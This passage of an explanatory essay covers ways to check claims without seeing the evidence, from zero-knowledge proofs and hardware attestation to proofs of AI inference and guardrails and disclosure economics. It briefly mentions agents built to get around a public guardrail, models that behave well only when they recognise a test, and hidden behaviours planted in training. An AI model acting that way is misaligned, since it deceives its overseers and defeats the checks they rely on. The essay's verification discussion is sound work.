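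She can still prove a limited statement about the hidden file, for example that the average on her coldest night was below 15 °C. The methods differ mainly in what the checker still has to trust.

| Method | What the checker receives | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof that a hidden file has a stated property | The mathematics and the checking software |
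| Attestation | A result signed by secure hardware | The maker of the hardware, and often the company that runs it |
| Inspection of a random sample | A report from an inspector | The inspector |

### Three colours and fifty edges

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines called edges. A three-colouring gives each point one of three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Finding one for a large graph can take impractically long, but checking one is quick.

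Suppose a claimant has a three-colouring of a graph with 50 edges and wants to convince a checker of this without revealing it.

1. She shuffles the colours at random, so that red might become blue, blue green, and green red.
2. She sends the checker a separate commitment to the colour of each point.
3. He picks one edge.
4. She opens the commitments for the two points it joins, and he checks that their colours differ.
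5. They start again with a new shuffle and new commitments.

If she has no valid colouring, at least one edge has the same colour at both ends, so he has at least a 1 in 50 chance of catching her in each round. One round is very weak evidence, but her chance of getting through 500 rounds uncaught is at most 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

The commitments stop the prover from changing the colours after she learns which edge the verifier picked. Because she shuffles the colours before each round, he can't piece the colouring together over many rounds. Each time, he sees only two different colours in random order, which he could have made up himself, so he learns nothing except that she has a colouring.

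For the same reason, a recording of the session wouldn't convince anybody else, because the two of them could have agreed on the edges beforehand. To convince the public, she can let a hash of all her commitments determine the edges. If she were cheating, she could keep trying new commitments until the hash gave edges that didn't expose her. With 500 rounds, this would take about 24,000 attempts, which is easy for a computer. With 2,000 rounds, it would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁷.

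In the 1970s computer scientists worked out how to turn any statement with a quickly checkable proof, including the tenant's statement about her file, into a colouring problem. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised the zero-knowledge proof for colourings, which therefore works for all such statements. Modern systems use equations, which are more efficient. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) gives simple rules for translating statements into this form. The condition *a* = *b* becomes (*a* − *b*)², which is zero only if the condition holds. Adding two of these expressions gives zero only if both conditions hold, because neither expression can be negative. Multiplying them gives zero if either condition holds.

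The statement becomes a claim that two polynomials are equal, which a checker can test at a single random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points. If the checker picks from 10¹⁸ possible points, they will miss a difference at most one time in a trillion.

### Comparing warheads without seeing inside

Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle some of its nuclear warheads. Inspectors need to confirm that the objects it presents are real warheads without learning their design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof for this.

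The inspectors first need a reference warhead that they believe is real, such as one they pick at random from the host country's deployed missiles. The host then sends a beam of neutrons through the reference and through the object it wants to dismantle, and detectors behind each count the neutrons that get through. The raw counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If 300 neutrons should reach a detector, the host starts it at 700. Behind a real warhead, every detector reads about 1,000, and the inspectors see a uniform picture. If a dummy lets 400 neutrons through at that spot, the detector reads 1,100.

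The host could cheat by starting the detector at 600 to suit the dummy. So it has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose which set goes behind which object. A set prepared for the dummy has a 50% chance of ending up behind the reference warhead and reading 900. After ten repetitions, the host's chance of going undetected is about 1 in 1,000.

This shows only that the two objects match. If the host had passed off a dummy as the reference, two identical dummies would pass every time.

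### How large a model a proof can cover

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed zero-knowledge proofs for AI test results, because outsiders otherwise have to trust the scores a company reports for a closed model. The company commits to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and then proves that a model with those weights gave the test answers. But the proof has to cover every multiplication the model does, and a language model does billions for each token.

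Proofs have become much faster to produce. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the time per token fell from 3,600 seconds to 1.5 in three years, according to *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026*, a note by a researcher who worked on the faster system. Proofs are now feasible for larger models too. The figures below, from *FlashProve-Next* (2026), *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) and *Maverick* (2026), are only roughly comparable because the hardware and the amount of text differ.

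| System | Size of the model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | 81 million weights | About an hour |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 59 seconds for a 1,024-token prompt and one new token |

Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve on 2 November 2026 and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary 24-thread processor. Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. The article also gives a proving speed of 110 tokens per second. At that speed, 1,024 tokens would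 take about nine seconds instead of 59, probably because several requests are proved together.

A provider would need to prove only a sample of its replies. If users demanded proofs for one reply in 1,000 and chose them only after the replies had arrived, the proofs would add GPU time equal to about 7 to 9% of what the provider uses to process prompts. About 300 such proofs would give users a 95% chance of catching a provider that sent 1% of requests to a cheaper model.

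However, the provider would have to run a version of the model that FlashProve can prove. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens, requires a model that uses only part of its network for each token, and covers a version that calculates in whole numbers and picks tokens deterministically. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test of 192 replies from ordinary software. None of them matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position, so a mismatch doesn't show that a provider has switched models. *FlashProve-Next* adds that systems of this kind don't allow for hidden instructions or hidden reasoning, which many commercial services use.

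The checking software needs checking too. Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that its protocol is secure, but the company doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Somebody has to read the Lean statements, as they do with OpenAI's manuscripts.

Checks are faster if the provider can reveal a small part of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to every intermediate number in the calculation and then opens one random path through the model. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took about 6 milliseconds, whereas a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. But each check reveals the weights along the path, and one check could miss a change elsewhere in the model.

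*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 review of tools for governing deployed AI systems, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output. FlashProve has not changed that. Its developers describe it as an unmaintained research prototype, and Anthropic has announced no plans to build it into Claude.

### Results signed by hardware

Attestation takes much less computation because the hardware runs the program almost normally and then signs a statement about what it ran. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter.

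1. The hardware loads a program into the protected area and computes the program's hash.
2. The claimant sends in her private data in encrypted form, and the program runs on it.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the program's hash and a hash of the result.
4. The checker verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key. He also computes the hash of the published program himself and compares it with the one in the statement.

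The tenant could run a public program that averages the overnight readings in her file, and the landlord would get a signed average without seeing the file. The signed statement can also include a hash of the file, so that the tenant can't later claim to have used a different one.

The landlord now has to trust the manufacturer, since anyone who extracted its signing key could sign whatever they liked. Researchers have published several attacks on these protected areas. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are unsure whether current AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and think that if they can't, a fix could take years.

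### A secret test of a secret model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies attestation to a common problem in auditing models. A developer won't give an auditor its model's weights, and the auditor won't give the developer the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. In the paper's scheme, each side encrypts its material and sends it to a protected area, which runs the test and releases only the overall score. A public log then records a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.

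They tried this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, on hardware that Amazon rents out. They used 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The protected model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed copy on a GPU. It gave toxic replies in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed copy.

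The protected area couldn't use a GPU, so it produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. In the paper's price table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected area, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary is for an ordinary processor without protection, where the same number of tokens cost $2.61.

The overhead matters less for an audit than for a public service. A test that used 100,000 tokens would cost under $6 and take about 15 hours, which is tolerable once but not for every customer's question. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to a factor of about five.

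They also suggest running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each checker can rely on the manufacturer he trusts. This makes it harder to pass off a false score but easier to steal the model or the questions, because a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak them.

### Proving that a filter ran

Some developers run AI agents with a guardrail, software that screens the agent's inputs and outputs, but users can't see whether it is on. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put a publicly available guardrail in a protected area and load the developer's private agent behind it. Each reply can then come with a signed statement that it passed through the guardrail.

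The researchers tested the system by altering a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a byte of the signed statement 100 times and the reply itself 100 times. The check detected every change. Protection made the guardrail and the agent 25 to 38% slower, and each signed statement added a tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one (19 cents instead of 1), mainly because the protected area needed more memory.

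Jin and colleagues warn that this is not proof of safety. One of the guardrails they used, Llama Guard 3, passed 46% of unsafe content and 89% of safe content, so a pass lowers the odds that a message is unsafe by only about half (0.46/0.89). A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent to get around it.

In their set-up, the agent's model and Llama Guard 3 ran on outside companies' servers. The signed statement covers only the program that sent the requests, so users still have to trust that those companies ran the right models.

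### What stays unproven

Neither a zero-knowledge proof nor an attestation shows that the hidden data are genuine. If the tenant's logger was on the windowsill, she can still produce a valid proof that her readings averaged 13 °C. A logger with its own signing key would stop her from editing the file, but not from moving the logger.

Neither of them shows that the test measures the right thing. Gabbay points out that certifying that a result meets a specification does not establish that the specification was the right one. Scher and Thiergart regard keeping a test secure as mostly a set of narrow technical problems, and making it effective as a long-term scientific project. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would still do so in a protected area.

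The public may also be using a different model from the one that passed. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by running the public service in a protected area as well, so each reply comes with a statement linking it to the audited model. FlashProve could provide the same link without secure hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a workshop on AI verification, describes proving which version is running as feasible and commercially useful. Without such a link, outsiders can repeat the test on the public version and compare the scores, but they would probably miss small changes.

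A model file's hash can show that a copy is unaltered, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that it reveals nothing about how the developer trained the model. With ordinary software, an outsider can often rebuild a program from its source code and compare hashes. But training a model twice with the same data and procedure gives different weights, partly because of the rounding differences that also make outputs vary. An outsider who repeats the training and gets a different hash therefore hasn't shown that the developer lied. An attacker who had planted a hidden behaviour during training could also publish the file with a correct hash.

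Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using hashes for the steps that give the same result every time, such as preparing the data, and attestation for the training itself. They note that nobody can yet do this for the largest models. Zero-knowledge proofs of training are also at an early stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times for models with up to 13 billion weights by adding up the times for individual operations on made-up data, not by proving a complete training run.

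### A random sample for a trusted inspector

Letting one trusted person look is often simpler. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records behind a published result. It commits to each record separately, and a critic then picks 60 at random. An inspector whom both sides accept compares those 60 with the patients' original notes and reports only how many don't match. If 5% of the records were false, the sample would have about a 5% chance of missing them all.

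The critic has to trust the inspector's honesty and competence, and the patients have to trust his discretion. But the inspector can check where the data came from, which a proof about the file can't show. He can read the handwriting in the notes or call a patient. An inspector could have tested Surgisphere's database by calling a few of its hospitals at random.

For AI, Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement, in which a data centre trusted by both sides reruns part of a developer's declared work. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready yet. But they call a data centre that rival governments would both trust "a tall order". Cryptography is most likely to be worth the extra overhead when the two sides can't agree on an inspector.

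## Judging a release, a partial release or a refusal

Many readers have no inspector or auditor to rely on and must judge a claim from a full release of the evidence, a partial release or a refusal. With a full release, they can check a sample. If they can't follow the files, they can find out who else has looked for errors in them. If they receive nothing, they can ask what an honest claimant would have done in the same position.

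### Checking twenty items

Suppose a tenants' association publishes a report on 400 cold bedrooms, with a logger file for each. A council officer has one afternoon, enough to compare 20 entries with their files. If 10% of the entries are wrong, 20 random checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰), and 29 checks have a 95% chance.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance that 20 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
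|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |

Twenty checks are worth an afternoon, because finding no errors in any of them is about eight times as likely if the report has no errors as if a tenth of it is wrong. That ratio would be almost the same for a report on 4,000 bedrooms or four million.

The officer has to choose the 20 entries at random, after the association has released everything. If the association knew her choices beforehand, it could correct only those. If she took the first 20, she would be reading the pages that authors tend to proofread most carefully.

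If one of the 20 is wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%, so she should check more. She should also look at whether the errors mostly go in one direction. Honest slips should make some rooms look colder and others warmer. Five honest slips would all make rooms look colder only 1 time in 32.

Random checks are bad at finding a single mistake that ruins the conclusion. The officer could compare all 400 entries with their files and never open the formula that averages them. So she should spend part of the afternoon on the few items that the conclusion depends on most.

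### The spreadsheet that somebody opened

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*. They reported that since the Second World War, advanced economies with public debt above 90% of annual output had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the paper when arguing for spending cuts.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a course assignment and couldn't. In 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their working spreadsheet. One of its formulas averaged only 15 of the 20 countries, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Herndon and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, recalculated average growth as 2.2%.

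The mistake in the formula accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the difference came from choices that the spreadsheet revealed. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out some early postwar years for three countries and given each country equal weight, however many years it spent above 90%. One year in New Zealand, when output fell by 7.6%, therefore counted as much as 19 years in the United Kingdom. With seven countries in the group, that year took more than a percentage point off the average. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the mistake in the formula but defended the weighting, and pointed out that growth was still lower in the countries with the most debt.

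The mistake sat in the file for three years, so it matters a great deal whether somebody has checked a claim or merely could have. Suppose a report has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a competent reviewer would find the flaw 70% of the time. If such a reviewer has examined the report and found nothing, the chance of a flaw drops to 7%. If the reader knows only that the files are online, and thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone competent has examined them, the absence of complaints lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 19%.

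### AI tools that look for mistakes

AI tools have made it much easier to check released files. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 published AI papers. They told it to look only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a miscalculated table, and had it review its own list to remove false alarms.

To measure the remaining false alarms, they took 60 papers in which the tool had reported at least one potentially serious mistake and checked all 316 of its reports on them by hand. They confirmed 263 (83%), so about one report in six was wrong. They had built the tool themselves, so they may have been a little generous. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that team members had co-written, and the tool found 60% of the planted mistakes.

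The tool reported at least one mistake in 2,481 of the 2,500 papers, so a critic who says only that AI found errors in a paper has said almost nothing about it. The reader needs to know what the errors are and whether they affect the conclusion. Human reviewers thought that 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes might affect the conclusion, and the tool had marked 62 of those 86 as serious.

Newer tests give a similar picture. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve systems on 30 papers with 357 planted errors. The highest detection rate was 71% in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine learning papers. On copies without planted errors, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, although other AI models did much of the judging. Mathematics was the main source of false alarms. In astrophysics, misquoted sources were the hardest errors to find. The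 one system that always had to open the cited papers caught 47% of them, and no other caught more than 27%. A person with an hour to check a paper could usefully spend it looking up the references.

AI tools also often miss omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported every measure, and no system mentioned either omission. He didn't measure false alarms, and someone would have had to sort through the best system's 512 comments on the ten papers.

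An AI tool's report is most useful for directing the reader to a particular line. The reader can recalculate one sum in a minute and then doesn't need to rely on the tool for it. If the tool finds no problems, that is weaker evidence, since it could have missed a third of the mistakes and most of the gaps.

### Readers who cannot check

Nobody can check everything, or even most things. The philosopher John Hardwig argued this in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), using a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment needed so many specialists that no single author could have done it all or vouched for every part from personal knowledge. Hardwig argued that if knowing something requires having the evidence oneself, then nobody knew the paper's result, not even the people who had obtained it. He preferred to say that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence,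 if they have good reasons to think that somebody else has it. On this view, insisting on thinking for oneself can be irrational.

That leaves the problem of choosing whom to rely on. Suppose one engineer blames the radiator for the cold bedroom, another blames the window, and the landlord can't follow either explanation. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use. The landlord can listen to the engineers argue and notice whether each answers the other's points. He can ask how many other engineers agree with each one, and check what qualified people think of them, including their credentials. He can also find out whether either has an interest in the answer, such as a business selling windows, and look up how their past diagnoses turned out.

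Goldman doubts most of these. A quick, confident answer may show only that an engineer is good at arguing. Past results are often the best guide, because a novice can sometimes judge them without understanding the method. Someone who doesn't know how astronomers predict an eclipse can still go outside at the stated time and see whether it happens. The landlord can ask an engineer's previous customers whether their bedrooms warmed up.

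Counting how many people agree is useful only if their opinions are to some extent independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, whether or not it is true. Once a novice knows what the guru thinks, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence. Panels of AI models have a milder form of this problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven families of models whose shared errors reduced them to about two independent votes. A reader whose report is approved by nine chatbots should be about as reassured as if two unconnected people had approved it.

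### What it means when a rival finds nothing

A reader who can't check a release benefits a lot if it has gone to someone who can and who wants to find fault with it. Suppose again that a report has a 20% chance of a serious flaw. A rival with the complete files would object 90% of the time if there is a flaw and, because rivals are inclined to object, 50% of the time if there isn't.

If a hostile reader objects, the chance of a flaw rises only to 31%, because he might well have objected anyway. If he has had the files for a month without objecting, the chance falls to just under 5%. His silence is therefore stronger evidence than his complaint, at least until someone has checked the complaint.

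Specific complaints are fairly easy to check. When Scholze and Stix disputed Mochizuki's proof, they named the corollary where they thought it failed, so other mathematicians could examine it without first deciding whether the two were fair-minded. Readers can check an objection to row 212 of a spreadsheet in the same way, but a complaint that the whole spreadsheet is a disgrace gives them nothing specific to look at.

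The reader still has to trust that the rival received the same files as everybody else, had the time and skill to examine them, and was free to publish what he found. A legal settlement or the hope of future work could keep him quiet. Rivals can also share an interest. For example, two AI companies that rely on the same flattering benchmark may both prefer not to question it. People trained in the same field may also make the same mistake without noticing, which is a reason to want critics from outside the field too.

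### Why good claimants should speak up

A refusal to release anything can also be evidence. Suppose five companies sell radiator additives, with qualities from 1 to 5. Each has a genuine laboratory certificate of its quality, which it can show or withhold but can't alter. Buyers know the five qualities but not which company has which, and they pay according to the quality they expect.

If every company stays silent, buyers expect the average quality, which is 3. The companies with qualities 4 and 5 can do better by showing their certificates. Once they do, buyers know that the silent companies have qualities 1, 2 and 3, so they expect an average of 2. The company with quality 3 can then do better by showing its certificate too.

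| Companies still silent | Average quality of the silent | Who gains by revealing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

In the end only the worst company has nothing to gain from speaking, and buyers can tell what its silence means. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, as Jiang explains in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University. Jiang also gives a general version. If everyone below some quality *v*\* stays silent, a company at exactly *v*\* must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so

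*v*\* = average quality of all companies at or below *v*\*

If qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is *v*\*/2. Only 0 equals half of itself, so everyone with a quality above 0 reveals it.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Claimants can stay silent but can't lie.
- They all have the evidence, and their audience knows that they have it.
- Revealing it costs nothing.
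- The audience has no other information about them.
- The audience works out what silence means.

Relaxing one of these assumptions can change the answer considerably. Suppose each company has only a 50% chance of having tested its additive, and buyers can't tell which ones have. A tested company with a quality of 2 can now stay silent and pass for an untested one. Companies with tested qualities of 3, 4 and 5 still reveal their results, but the silent companies average about 2.6, not much below the 3 that buyers would expect from a company they knew nothing about. So before a reader treats silence as a sign of a bad result, she should find out whether the claimant has the evidence, as a company that has boasted about a test result plainly does.

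### People are too kind to silence

Jin, Luca and Martin tested the argument in a laboratory at Harvard Business School (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). The numbers here come from the 2018 revision of their 2015 working paper.

In each round, a computer paired people at random and showed one of them, the sender, a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report it truthfully or say nothing, and the other person, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. The 324 participants played 45 rounds. Some learned the true number after every round, while others learned nothing until the end.

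Senders mostly followed the theory for high numbers. They reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s more than 80% of the time. But they reported 1s only 11% of the time and 2s only 44.5% of the time, although the theory predicts 100% for 2s.

| | Average number when the sender stayed silent | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 1.80 | 2.28 |
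| Feedback after every round, changing roles | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Receivers guessed too high in all three versions. Without feedback, they guessed about 2.25 on average, so a sender with a 2 did better by keeping quiet. Senders understood this and estimated the receivers' guesses fairly accurately. People who played both roles were still too trusting as receivers, even though they were shrewd as senders.

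Repeated feedback made receivers' guesses more accurate. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who learned the answer each time guessed 1.50 on average when the true average was 1.46, while those with fixed roles and no feedback still guessed 2.18 when it was 1.59. Multiplying the stakes by ten left receivers' losses about the same, and showing people how often senders had withheld each number didn't improve their guesses.

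Most participants were students playing for about $27, and people who judge evidence for a living may do better. But few readers get the kind of feedback that helped the participants, because someone who gives a silent company the benefit of the doubt may never find out what it was hiding. It seems sensible to mark silent claimants down by more than feels polite, without assuming the worst. In the experiment, the right guess for silent senders was about 1.7, so always assuming the worst would have been too harsh on those with 2s and 3s.

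### Good claimants who stay silent

Good claimants sometimes have their own reason to keep quiet. In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2017) change one of the assumptions by giving the audience some prior information, such as gossip about a restaurant. Among claimants who hold a certificate, the worst then gain the most from showing it, because they can rely least on the gossip. The audience may therefore suspect that anyone who shows a certificate barely qualified for it.

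Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and anyone at 0.4 or above has a pass certificate. The audience has also heard a rumour about each claimant, and the chance that it is favourable equals the claimant's quality. If nobody shows a certificate, the audience's best estimate is 2/3 after a good rumour and 1/3 after a bad one. A claimant of quality *q* can therefore expect an estimate of

*q* × 2/3 + (1 − *q*) × 1/3 = 1/3 + *q*/3

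Someone who barely passed can expect 0.47 from staying silent. If the audience assumes that anyone who shows a certificate barely passed, she gets only 0.4 by showing hers. So she doesn't show it, and better claimants have even more reason not to. If the pass mark were 0.6, the weakest holder could expect 0.53 from silence and 0.6 from showing the certificate, so holders would no longer all stay silent.

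Silence is one possible outcome at a pass mark of 0.4, but if the audience expects everyone who passed to show the certificate, they all do. In a variant where rumours identify the very best more reliably, claimants between 0.4 and 0.87 show their certificates and those above 0.87 rely on their reputations. Harbaugh and To find that full disclosure becomes the only outcome if the standard is demanding enough, the grades are fine enough or the audience's expectations are low enough.

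They compared this with how economists at 26 public universities in California used titles such as "Dr" and "Professor" in 2004. Everyone in the sample had a doctorate.

| | Universities with a doctoral programme | Universities without one |
|---|---|---|
| Used a title in their voicemail greeting | 6 of 128 (5%) | 33 of 121 (27%) |
| Used a title on a course syllabus | 1 of 124 (1%) | 29 of 70 (41%) |

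The pattern fits because students at the more prestigious universities already assume that their lecturers have doctorates, so using the title adds little and might look needy. But people in the same department copy one another's habits, so a few hundred economists from 26 departments provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. The two kinds of university could also differ in formality for reasons unrelated to modesty.

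Under the theory, some silences are much more excusable than others. A reader shouldn't hold it against a famous laboratory that its report doesn't list everyone's degrees, since she would have guessed them. Withholding the raw record behind a surprising result is harder to excuse, because the record is demanding to produce and the laboratory's reputation is little evidence that this particular result is right. Harbaugh and To also point out that a rule requiring everyone to disclose removes the awkwardness of disclosing, because nobody looks anxious for complying with it.

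### Half a folder, or none

With a partial release, a reader can often work out how much the missing part could matter. Suppose the tenants' association put loggers in 400 bedrooms but publishes only 300 files, and 240 of those 300 bedrooms, or 80%, fell below 15 °C. The true share for all 400 would be 60% if every missing bedroom was warm and 85% if every one was cold. The published files are therefore enough to show that most of the bedrooms were cold, but not that three-quarters of them were.

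The true figure is between 60% and 85%, and the best estimate depends on who chose the 300 files and how. If the council picked them at random, 80% is a good estimate. If the association picked them and won't explain how, the reader should lean towards 60%, for the same reason that buyers put a lower value on a company that withholds information.

A flat refusal is easier to interpret if the claimant has turned down several ways of showing the evidence. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and claimants refuse to publish their records 40% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false. A refusal to publish lowers the chance to 33%, which is still substantial because claimants may have honest reasons to refuse, such as privacy. If the claimant also refuses to let an agreed inspector examine the records in confidence, and claimants refuse both requests 5%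 of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the two refusals together lower the chance from 50% to 8%.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to leave technical traces out of its public report on GTG-1002, so readers can infer fairly little from that omission alone. Surgisphere, by contrast, wouldn't show its records even to the reviewers its own co-authors had commissioned. Readers should therefore ask for a second form of evidence, one that is easier to provide or more private, before drawing conclusions from a refusal to provide the first.

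### The case against demanding everything

A reader who learns all this could become too demanding. Preparing evidence takes money or time. A company can pay someone to write a data dictionary, while a tenant has to do it after work. Readers who believe only claimants who send a perfect package will end up favoring those with staff.

Suppose showing a certificate costs each additive company the equivalent of 1.2 points of quality. Numbers 4 and 5 still gain by showing theirs. Number 3 would be left with 1.8, which is less than the average of 2 for numbers 1 to 3, so it stays silent along with numbers 1 and 2. A buyer who assumed that every silent company was a 1 would underrate numbers 2 and 3.

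The best reply is to ask for less. The landlord can do without a data dictionary if the tenant sends the logger's unedited file and answers a question or two. He can also offer to cover the expensive part by lending her a logger or paying for the inspection. A fair demand depends on both the stakes and what the claimant can manage, so a tenant who wants a new radiator shouldn't have to provide as much documentation as a drug trial.

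Some requests for evidence are meant to stall or to provoke a refusal rather than to find anything out. A landlord who wants to put off buying a radiator could ask for the receipt for his tenant's temperature logger, then its calibration certificate, then readings from last winter, until spring arrives. He could also demand exactly the records that would reveal which nights she spent away, then complain when she withholds them.

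It helps to ask him what result would change his mind. If he can't name one, the tenant can reasonably stop answering. If he can, she has a limited list to work through and can send the same reply to everyone who asks later. But claimants also find it convenient to call their critics malicious. A hostile person's request may still be a good one, and the errors he finds are real whatever his motives. Researchers who don't answer requests for data have often just lost the file or fallen behind on email, so a reader shouldn't be quick to assume bad faith from them either.

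The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, that transparency removes secrecy but does little to stop deception, which is the greater threat to trust. Publishing more material can make the important parts harder to find. People who expect the public to read everything they write may also become less candid, so the published record can get less honest as it grows.

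O'Neill is right about much of what organisations publish in the name of transparency. A company that releases ten thousand pages without an index has been open without informing anyone. But she also wanted people to have the means to judge whom to trust, rather than trust blindly, and a well-prepared record gives them some. A logger file is also harder to soften than a memo. It would be reasonable to ask the tenant for her readings but not for her private messages about the landlord.

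C. Thi Nguyen goes further in *Transparency Is Surveillance*. He notes that experts often act on reasons that take years of training to appreciate. If outsiders insist on a justification they can understand, an expert may make one up and hide her real reasons. Nguyen thinks it is worse if she complies sincerely, because she then does only what she can justify to people without her training, and her expertise goes to waste.

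An engineer may hear that a pump is failing before the pressure gauge shows it. If the landlord will pay for a new pump only when the reading drops below a set figure, she could misreport it. More likely, she will wait for it to drop, and the boiler will fail in January. The landlord gets a reason he can understand but loses the benefit of her judgement. Other work that relies on practised judgement, such as teaching or medicine, could suffer in the same way.

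Nguyen accepts that oversight exposes bias and corruption, and thinks that people have to weigh this against the damage it does. One way to improve the trade-off is to check the engineer's results instead of asking for her reasons, as the landlord did when he had a mechanic open forty boilers. This works less well where results take decades to appear or nobody agrees on how to measure them, and an engineer who knows her results are being checked may avoid the difficult boilers. Another engineer could judge her reasons directly, though two people in the same trade may cover for each other. For pumps, at least, the landlord can let her decide by ear which ones to replace, and keep the old ones for the mechanic to inspect.
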